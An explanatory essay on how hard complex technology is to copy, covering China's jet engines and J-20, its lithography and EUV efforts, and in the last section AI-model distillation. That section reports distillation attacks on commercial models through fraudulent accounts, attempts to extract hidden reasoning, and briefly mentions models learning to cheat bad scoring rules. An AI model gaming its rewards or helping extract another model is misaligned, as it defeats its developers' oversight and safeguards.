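Engines were China's worst problem. In a modern jet engine, the gas reaching the turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, coat it against heat and give it tiny holes for cooling air. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that impurities in the casting or slight differences in the holes' width can cause a catastrophe.

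A copier with a sample blade can find out which metals it contains, but not how the foundry grew the crystal. The parts may also be hard to reach. Lovell and Farley (2018) mention a Russian claim that nobody can reach the core of the engine in the Su-35, a later development of the Su-27, without breaking it, though Russia had an interest in discouraging its customer from trying.

China had worked on engines of this type since the 1980s and spent about $22 billion on a combat engine between 2010 and 2015. When it built its own version of the Su-27, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours at one point, compared with 400 for the Russian aircraft. The engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines and later ones with a stopgap Chinese model, but at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s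 that performed had Russian engines again. Some of this account rests on anonymous sources, but the Russian engines at Zhuhai were publicly visible.

### Are two cases enough?

Two cases are limited evidence for a claim about 150 years. Andrea Gilli told Gady that he and his brother had picked the most important weapons of each period. They also picked China because its money, trade and stolen data should have made it an easy case for their opponents. If China could not copy quickly, few other countries could.

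That is a good reason to study China, but there is another possible explanation. Weapons take everyone, including the leader, longer to develop than they did in 1906, so a follower would need more years today even if copying still saved the same share of the work. Testing whether copying has lost its advantage requires the follower's time as a share of the leader's, and the article gives enough information to calculate that only for the J-20.

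Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, doubted that the two cases were comparable. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he called Dreadnought an "architectural" innovation, meaning that it mainly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth came from cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern comparison, which China seems to have mastered more easily than stealth.

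The brothers answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They agreed that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others, but thought the growth in complexity since 1906 outweighed this. They also questioned the labels. Dreadnought's turbines had reached warships only in the late 1890s, and the Royal Navy was still choosing between rival fire-control systems in 1913. The F-22, by contrast, improved on older aircraft. It looks about as big as a marble on radar, while the older F-117 looks about as big as a golf ball.

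This reply weakens their comparison in a way they did not discuss, because Germany may have caught up faster partly by having less to catch up on. If Dreadnought's key parts were new to everyone, Britain led in them by only a few years, and the ship had just made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete. If the F-22 refined thirty years of American work on engines and stealth, China had to make up all thirty years.

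### Does a copy have to be as good?

Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis said that coming second may be worth little. A stealth aircraft has to beat radar, and a few badly tightened fasteners can make it fail. They added that China had chosen to compete with the F-22 directly instead of looking for a cheaper way to counter it, since the J-20 lacked the cannon and engine power for close combat.

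This is persuasive for a fight between a J-20 and an F-22, but J-20s could also threaten the slow tankers and radar aircraft that American fighters rely on, or defend the Chinese coast in large numbers. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that China's stealth fighters can be a serious threat without matching the American ones in every respect. A US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) found that China credits American success to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a wider air campaign. If so, even a perfect copy of the F-22 would not have given China the same capability.

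### Missiles, trade and political will

Farley thought the theory explained little about simpler weapons. Many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do depends more on their governments' aims than on technical difficulty. He put nuclear weapons in the same group, which seems doubtful because the British needed thousands of staff to build theirs, even with Los Alamos veterans. Mauro Gilli conceded to Gady that weapons for attacking ships and aircraft are often much cheaper than their targets, but argued that China was still building aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines, so it either doubted its missiles or was wasting money. But a country can trust its missiles and still want carriers for tasks that missiles cannot do.

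Farley also notes that the article leaves out export controls and intellectual property law, which slow a follower down too, and the legal arms trade, which may spread know-how better than hacking does. China's experience gives him some support, because Russian specialists trained workers in person, which stolen files cannot do. It is difficult to say how much of China's delay came from complexity and how much from Western refusals to sell.

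The brothers most often heard the objection that a country with enough political will can copy complex technology. They answered that some skills take a long time to learn, however badly a government wants them.

### Chinese engines and aircraft since 2019

According to the defence publisher Janes, J-20s with a Chinese engine, the WS-10C, in place of the Russian one began to appear at the Chengdu factory in about September 2019. The WS-10C was still a stopgap. The J-20's designers had always meant it to have the more powerful WS-15, as The Diplomat's *China’s J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023) explains, but China's engine industry was far behind the rest of its aircraft industry.

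The WS-15 arrived slowly. It first flew on a J-20 in early 2022, according to the defence site 19FortyFive. Pictures from a test flight in June 2023 were too grainy for observers to be sure which engine they showed. The first clear image came in September 2024, according to The Aviationist's *China’s J-20A Prototype Captured in First Clear Image with WS-15 Engine* (2024). In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A, the upgraded version, flying with what appeared to be WS-15s. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reported that the jet had the yellow primer typical of newly built aircraft. By June, 19FortyFive was reporting limited production, with wider use expected during 2026 and 2027.

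Army Recognition dates the start of WS-15 development to the 1990s, so the engine took about thirty years. The J-20A flew at Zhuhai for the first time in December 2026, but *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, still treated the change to the WS-15 and the speed of delivery to combat units as the main open questions. Photographs can show that an engine flies but not how many hours it lasts between overhauls, which is where earlier Chinese engines failed.

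The J-20 fleet is also expanding at an impressive pace, according to *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026), though China publishes no total. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s before production stopped in 2011. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35A, took part in the same rehearsal at Zhuhai. Asia Sentinel's *China's Copycat Fighter* argues that the J-35 appeals to foreign buyers because it is good enough and cheaper than the F-35.

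At the end of 2024 two completely new Chinese combat aircraft appeared, the Chengdu J-36 and another from Shenyang. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* says they should have ended the idea that China only copies the West. It also describes the KJ-600, a Chinese radar aircraft that follows the American E-2 Hawkeye so closely that the same tail fin lacks a moving rudder on both aircraft. Chinese engineers apparently copy an existing design when it suits them and otherwise create their own.

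### Did China copy slowly or stop copying?

The Gillis were right that money and stolen data would not give China a short cut on engines, but they were too pessimistic about the result, or at least about how soon it would come. In 2019 they doubted that the WS-15, then under development, would be powerful enough, and cited experts who saw poor near-term prospects of narrowing the gap. Seven years later the engine was in production. That still fits their claim well, since they had said that catching up would take far more time and money than people assumed, not that China was bound to fail. China seems to have built up an engine industry over three decades until it could make an engine of its own, so the WS-15 is hardly an example of successful reverse engineering.

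It is unclear whether the J-20 was an attempt to copy the F-22. The Gillis think it was, and they treat its canards as a sign that the attempt failed, perhaps because China lacked the software to keep a stealthier shape stable. But its designers may have wanted a different aircraft, suited to the engines they expected to have, and outsiders cannot tell from the airframe alone which explanation is right. If the J-20 was never meant as a copy, the twenty years it took show how long China needed to develop a stealth fighter with some foreign help, not how long it takes to copy one.

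China also had a fairly fixed target. The Soviet bloc had to catch up with a new IBM range every few years, but the F-22 went out of production six years before the J-20 entered service. China's lag was twelve years if measured from the F-22's entry into service to the J-20's, and about twenty-one if measured to a J-20 with the intended engine.

The new designs suggest that work on the J-20 left China better able to build its own aircraft, much as work on the Tu-4 had done for Tupolev's suppliers. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes experts who say the J-20 marks a shift from follower to leader, but the claim comes from the Chinese government's own press. A 19FortyFive commentary points out that no Chinese stealth fighter has the combat record of the F-22 or F-35. The J-36's unfamiliar shape is good evidence that its designers were not copying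 an American fighter in service, but it reveals very little about the engines and software inside, which the Gillis considered the hardest parts to get right.

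## China's attempts to build advanced lithography machines

Chinese firms have been working on lithography machines for chipmaking since at least 2002, but they still cannot make the most advanced kind, which uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, which chipmakers need to make the most advanced processors economically, including those that train AI models. For comparison, Chinese engineers took about thirty years to put the WS-15 jet engine into production.

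Chinese engineers have more to work from than most earlier engineers who tried to copy complex technology. Chinese factories run about 1,400 of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and some former ASML engineers now work in China. But ASML has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine there, so nobody in China has a complete one to take apart.

### How a lithography scanner works

A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across, with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography scanner then sends light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so the scanner moves the wafer and repeats the exposure about a hundred times. The chipmaker develops the resist, etches the pattern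 into the material below and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the ones beneath it.

The finest pattern a scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the last lens or mirror can focus. The smallest possible spacing between parallel lines printed in one exposure is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so at a numerical aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 20 nm, though ASML's first model for volume production managed about 26 nm.

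### Why owning an EUV machine is not enough

ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tons and cost around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). An engineer who took one apart would learn what every part was, but much less about how to make the parts or get them to work together.

In ASML's machines, the light source fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 °C that gives off EUV light. A weaker pulse flattens each drop first so that the main pulse hits more of the tin. A curved mirror called the collector focuses the light at the point where it enters the rest of the machine. Tin also lands on the collector, so hydrogen has to flow past to keep it clean. Someone copying the machine could measure the nozzle and the laser,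 but could not learn from the hardware alone which drop size, pulse timing and gas flow keep the collector working for months.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at best about 70 per cent of the light, so ten in a row pass on less than 3 per cent. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and each takes months to make. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that if one of these mirrors were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. To measure such a surface, a copier would need instruments roughly as accurate as Zeiss's own, and even a perfect measurement would not show how Zeiss polished the mirror.

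Air absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum. In that vacuum, vapour from a cable, glue or lubricant can leave a film on the mirrors. Someone copying the machine can identify the glue that ASML chose, but not the glues it rejected or how its workers clean the parts before assembly.

The wafer stage carries the wafer under the light while the mask moves four times as fast in the opposite direction. ASML specifies at least 125 wafers an hour for its NXE:3400B, with 96 exposures on each, which leaves at most 0.3 seconds per exposure, including the time to change wafers. The stage floats on magnets in a vacuum. An engineer can take the magnets and motors apart, but the software that keeps the stage steady is as hard to recover as the software in a stealth fighter. Each machine also has its own small errors, which its makers measure and correct for, and those corrections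 would be useless in a copy.

Alignment depends even more on software. Before each wafer is exposed, sensors find marks that earlier layers left on it and map its height and distortion, and the machine adjusts the image to fit. ASML specified that its EUV machines of the late 2010s would align two layers made on the same machine to within 1.4 nm, roughly the width of six silicon atoms. ASML's engineers help set up the machines in the customer's factory and visit regularly to maintain them. In heise online's view, the machines are not worth much to China without this support.

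### Advanced chips from imported machines

Chinese chipmakers have made advanced chips without EUV. They split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, a method called multiple patterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022. The "7 nm" label is a marketing name and does not measure anything on the chip.

SMIC's latest process, N+3, makes the main processor for a Huawei phone. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took one apart and found that its finest metal lines were 32.5 nm apart. Splitting a pattern in two gets a DUV machine down to about 36 nm at best, so SMIC had to go further. According to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*, it used quadruple patterning and changed the transistor design. This gave N+3 a density of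 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, 5 per cent more than N6, a process from the Taiwanese firm TSMC that does use EUV.

SMIC still trails the leaders. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on the same processor, found N+3 significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Shilov (2026) adds in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 does not match the speed or efficiency of modern processes.

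The cost is harder to establish. Chris Mack, a lithography expert, told Tom's Hardware in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that, by the industry's rule of thumb, three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. Each extra exposure also risks misplacing the pattern. Designers can allow for this by leaving more space around each feature, but that makes the chip bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

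Suppose that making a chip without EUV makes it 20 per cent larger and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, from 80 to 60 per cent. Each wafer would then produce 37.5 per cent fewer working chips, and each working chip would cost 60 per cent more, before counting the extra exposures. These numbers are illustrative because SMIC's real yield is not known. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested forecasts significant yield problems for N+3.

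The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in June 2026 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT got only about a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors. It attributed about a third of the shortfall to CXMT's older process, so the firm would still be well behind with a newer one. But the American firm Micron made competitive memory with DUV alone for longer than its rivals by designing its products around the machines it had. Mack warns that memory is much easier to make than processors because its structures repeat. He doubts that chips of the 3 nm or 2 nm class could ever be profitable without EUV.

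SMIC's engineers have become very good at using lithography machines, but using the machines is not enough to learn how to build one. They made these chips mostly with equipment SMIC bought before 2022.

### SMEE and the first domestic immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the best-known Chinese maker of lithography machines. It sells older "dry" machines, which use light of 365 and 248 nm and no layer of water. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* (Global Times, November 2026) reports the company's claims that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese factories and are available more than 92 per cent of the time. Global Times is a state newspaper, and outsiders have not checked the figures. SMEE says only that it is closing the gap in speed and in overlay, which is how accurately one layer lines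 up with another.

Earlier Chinese announcements have not always led to machines in factories. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled that China drew attention a few years ago by claiming to have a machine that used 193 nm light, but said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

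The immersion machines that appeared in July 2026 are better documented, though much of the account depends on unnamed sources. The technology site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Potkin's Reuters report, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Company records show that two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Potkin's one source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, and that its machine was still far behind ASML's. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its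 first five machines and that chip factories were testing them.

Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a handful of immersion machines differs from making ones suitable for high-volume production, which must stay fast and accurate over thousands of wafers. Twenty-five machines would also equal less than 2 per cent of the ASML DUV machines already in China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* says the Aishengna machines are mainly for 28 nm chips, which go into cars and home appliances, and that Chinese DUV machines reportedly still contain Japanese parts.

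Still, the machines came sooner than some people expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that China would produce immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, presents the July news as evidence against that forecast. Five machines under test hardly refute it, but if 20 more reach factories in 2027 and work, the forecast date will look too late.

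A domestic scanner would also need domestic supplies, but Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The same article puts the first viable Chinese scanner able to make 7 nm chips in 2038. ASML has dominated immersion lithography for about two decades, so China would be around twenty years behind even if it succeeded in 2027.

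### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said the team had finished it in early 2025, that it filled almost an entire factory floor and that it was producing EUV light. It had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

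The effort Reuters' sources describe resembles the Tu-4 project in several ways. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get bonuses. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Some parts come from older ASML machines, which banks regularly auction, and middlemen sometimes hide the buyer's identity. The sources said the prototype also uses Nikon and Canon components that are under export restrictions. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

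Tupolev could compare every part with one from a working bomber. The Shenzhen team has EUV components but, as far as anyone has reported, no complete machine, so it cannot easily tell whether a fault lies in a part or in how the parts fit together. The engineers first tried to match the size of ASML's machine and failed, then made theirs many times larger to get more power.

The team's biggest advantage is its former ASML employees, without whom, according to Reuters' sources, copying the machines would have been nearly impossible. China began recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Recruiters particularly sought retired engineers born in China, because they had the knowledge but faced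 fewer professional restrictions.

The law has given ASML little protection. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

The recruits may also explain which parts of the machine work. Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's light-source technology, now leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, and the prototype produces light. An optics institute in Changchun got that light into the prototype's optical system, but the mirrors still need a lot of work and are the biggest problem. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, and Reuters mentions no recruits from there. This pattern fits Collins's view that a group can hold knowledge that no single member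 has. ASML says it lets only selected employees see EUV information, so even its veterans may know only their own part of the machine.

Secrecy may also make it harder for the team to pool what it knows. Tupolev's bureau displayed its components, but Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, and one source said they do not know what the others are doing.

Almost everything reported about the prototype comes from unnamed people, and Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. The recruitment drive is easier to confirm because Reuters also used policy documents, patent filings and auction listings. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that Chinese EUV tools were under development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

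### What a 15-watt light source could do

Two Chinese start-ups unveiled EUV light sources in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Langdao Silex, was founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory and exhibited its source at an industry fair in Shanghai. It claims more than 15 watts of EUV light, more than 100 hours of continuous running and 90 per cent domestic components. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company did not switch the source on at the fair.

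Each patch of photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source has to expose the wafer for longer. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, says that 250 watts was enough for about 125 wafers an hour, or 28.8 seconds per wafer. Suppose that changing and moving the wafer takes 10 of those seconds, with no light falling on it. In the other 18.8 seconds, the source delivers 250 × 18.8 = 4,700 joules. A 15-watt source would need 4,700 / 15 = 313 seconds to deliver as much. With the 10 seconds added, it could print about 11 wafers an hour.

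Langdao's 15 watts probably can't be compared directly with ASML's 250, because the two figures seem to come from different points in the machine. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after the collector has gathered the light. Tom's Hardware thinks Langdao measured it at the plasma, because the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light. Langdao's other figures also suggest this. It lists a 1,000-watt laser and says that more than 2 per cent of the laser's energy becomes EUV light. At 2 per cent, the plasma would emit 20 watts, and a collector that reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light reaching it would deliver no more than about 14.

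The table also includes ASML's plan for a 1,000-watt source and a case for Langdao in which a third of the light reaches the intermediate focus. That fraction is a guess. The first column of results uses the dose in ASML's specification, 20 millijoules per square centimetre. The second uses 40, which the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries assumed when it modelled the economics of EUV in 2016.

| Power at the intermediate focus | Wafers per hour, dose of 20 | Wafers per hour, dose of 40 |
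|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W (ASML's plan) | 245 | 186 |
| 250 W (ASML's first production sources) | 125 | 76 |
| 15 W (Langdao's claim at face value) | 11 | 6 |
| 5 W (if a third of Langdao's light arrives) | 4 | 2 |

Assuming that the machine loses no time between exposures would lower the 15-watt figure from 11 wafers an hour to 7.5. Either way, the machine would be at least ten times too slow for a chip factory. Meanwhile, ASML plans to reach 330 wafers an hour by about 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than the table shows for 1,000 watts, so ASML presumably also intends to cut the time between exposures.

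A production source also has to keep running for much longer than Langdao's 100 hours, which is less than a week. GlobalFoundries' 2016 assumptions, which it called cautiously optimistic, were that EUV machines would be available only 73 per cent of the time and would need six new collectors a year.

Langdao's staff at the fair expected series production of its EUV source to take another three to five years and said the main tasks were increasing its power and making it stable over the long term, according to the Russian article *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Langdao is also working on a more powerful source but has not disclosed its output.

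In November the second start-up, EUVIC Optics of Shenzhen, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singapore fund Vertex Ventures. EUVIC also claims to have a working prototype. According to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*, its design differs from ASML's in using solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers and an array of small mirrors instead of one large collector. TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese* says the mirror array should be cheaper and easier to make. The company thinks the prototype could be used to inspect chips and develop photoresist, which need much less light than printing wafers does.

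Ahn told Jo that this sort of announcement meant little for commercial chip production, since a South Korean firm, Esol, could just as truthfully claim to have built an EUV light source and printed a pattern with it. He thought China's publicity might be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Another Korean professor pointed to the pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract money. The experts Jo consulted doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

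### From prototype to product at ASML

ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and began installing machines at research partners in 2006. The industry had hoped to use EUV in production from about 2010, but the light source was too weak. Bits&Chips calls this by far the main reason for a delay of almost a decade. An early model, the NXE:3100, printed between 6 and 60 wafers an hour. Samsung and TSMC introduced the first commercial EUV processes in 2018 and 2019. ASML told Reuters that developing EUV had taken nearly two decades and billions of euros, and heise online says that the company almost ran out of money along the way.

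The Shenzhen prototype came 24 years after ASML's. At ASML's pace, commercial chips would follow in about 2043, but China could be faster because its engineers know that a strong enough light source is possible and roughly how to make one. ASML spent years unsure whether anyone could. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that this was China's advantage and that he had no doubt the technology was feasible, only about how long it would take.

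Reuters describes China's goal for 2028 as producing working chips with the prototype, which is less ambitious than the commercial production ASML reached in 2019. A laboratory could meet that goal with one good chip from a slow and unreliable machine. Even if China succeeds, it may still be years from a machine that a chipmaker would choose to buy.

Experience with DUV machines is not enough to bring an EUV machine to market. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon had sold lithography machines for decades and both worked on EUV, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. They had most of what Chinese firms lack, including good lenses, precise stages and customers among the leading chipmakers, and no export controls kept them from buying foreign parts. ASML relied on Zeiss for mirrors, the German firm Trumpf for lasers and the American firm Cymer for the light source, and worked closely with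 its customers.

Nikon and Canon also had less reason to keep developing EUV machines than a Chinese maker would. Their customers could buy from ASML, and a late second supplier could have hoped for only part of a small market. A Chinese maker would have no competitor at home, because ASML cannot sell EUV machines in China.

### Do export controls slow China down?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and introduced sweeping export controls of its own in 2022. The Netherlands also restricts some advanced DUV machines. Reuters' sources, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The controls also keep Zeiss mirrors and ASML's service engineers out of Chinese EUV work, and these are probably the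 hardest to replace.

The opposite argument is that the controls create customers for Chinese machines that nobody would otherwise buy. In an open market, SMIC would have little reason to test an Aishengna scanner that is far from matching ASML's. The threat of further restrictions gives it a good reason, since even a poor domestic machine could be useful if SMIC lost access to foreign ones. Ahn told Korea JoongAng Daily that constant customer feedback is essential for building up the technology, and that this is where ASML is strong. The controls may be giving Aishengna customers who can provide that feedback.

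ASML's finance chief makes a similar case against the MATCH Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026. It would stop maintenance and spare parts for the roughly 1,400 ASML DUV machines in China. He said it would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has an interest in saying so, because China provided about 16 per cent of its sales in the first half of 2026. Those sales also show that SMEE and Aishengna cannot yet count on the domestic market, because Chinese chipmakers still buy ASML's older DUV machines in large numbers.

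The timing of China's efforts does not settle the argument. The recruitment drive began in 2019, a year after the American pressure on the Netherlands, which suggests that the controls spurred it on. But SMEE had started 17 years earlier, when Chinese firms could buy foreign machines much more freely, and it still had no competitive immersion scanner when the controls began, so an open market had not given China advanced lithography either.

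The controls probably hurt China more than they help it in the short run. Their effect over ten or twenty years is much harder to judge, because it depends on whether the protected firms learn quickly enough to make up for the parts and advice they cannot get. The MATCH Act would increase both the harm and the benefit. Chinese chipmakers would have to order more domestic machines, but as their ASML machines broke down, they would have fewer working production lines on which to test the domestic ones.

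## Copying an AI model by training on its outputs

China's EUV engineers have parts to take apart but apparently no complete machine. A company that wants to copy a rival's AI model, by contrast, can ask the complete, working model questions and read the answers, but it cannot take the model apart.

The usual way to learn from those answers is distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of using millions of questions to distil American models without permission. Researchers disagree about how much this helped.

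### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, described the original form of distillation in 2015. The student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities instead of only the answer the teacher gave. If the teacher gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

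*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the formula gives the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
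| mug | 3 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| bowl | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The student calculates its own probabilities, *q*ᵢ, at the same temperature, and training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

*L* = −*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A higher temperature gives the unlikely tokens more influence, so the student also learns that "mug" is a much better guess than "bowl". Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly *T*², and the factor at the front of the loss corrects for this. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer.

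This method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes two ways developers have got around this limit. They can match the models' internal layers instead of their outputs, or translate one vocabulary into the other.

An outsider usually cannot use the original method. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model do not give customers the information it needs. The customer sees only the word "cup". Training on that word uses the simpler loss −log *q*(cup), which carries no information about "mug" or "bowl".

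An outsider could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Of 1,000 answers, about 867 would be "cup", 117 "mug" and 16 "bowl". But a 2,000-token answer contains 2,000 such choices, too many to estimate this way. Outsiders instead collect many different answers and train the student model to predict their text. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this than "distillation".

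### What the answers leave out

Text can pass on anything the teacher does in writing. A student can learn the steps of a proof, the layout of a good report or how to choose which program to run next. It can also learn from the teacher's judgement if developers ask the teacher to grade other models' answers.

A copier cannot see the leader's weights or training data. The answers also reveal little about the leader's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Engineers have to design those tasks and scoring rules, and a model can learn to cheat if a rule is bad. The copier also cannot see the leader's failed experiments, much as Collins's laser builders could not learn from a published article which details mattered.

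Some of the most useful text is hidden too. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show customers only a summary or nothing. Google's Gemini displayed its reasoning at first, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped because it feared distillation. Several of the 2026 accusations concern attempts to obtain this hidden text.

Distillation has an advantage over earlier methods of copying, because a student model can learn a tacit skill from thousands of examples without anyone putting it into words. The engineers who train it may learn much less, since they know that the examples worked but not how the original developer produced the skill. The Soviet programmers who translated IBM's operating systems without understanding the design were in a similar position.

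Copying may also fail to transfer the original model's safety training, because a developer collecting answers to programming questions has no reason to collect the model's refusals. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

### The accusations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost much less to train. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

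Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, Moonshot sought those as well as data analysis and image understanding, and DeepSeek asked for reasoning and for grades on other answers.

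OpenAI and Google made similar statements that month. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had been systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google's threat analysts reported attempts against Gemini and said such attacks had increased over the previous year. The three companies that Anthropic named did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

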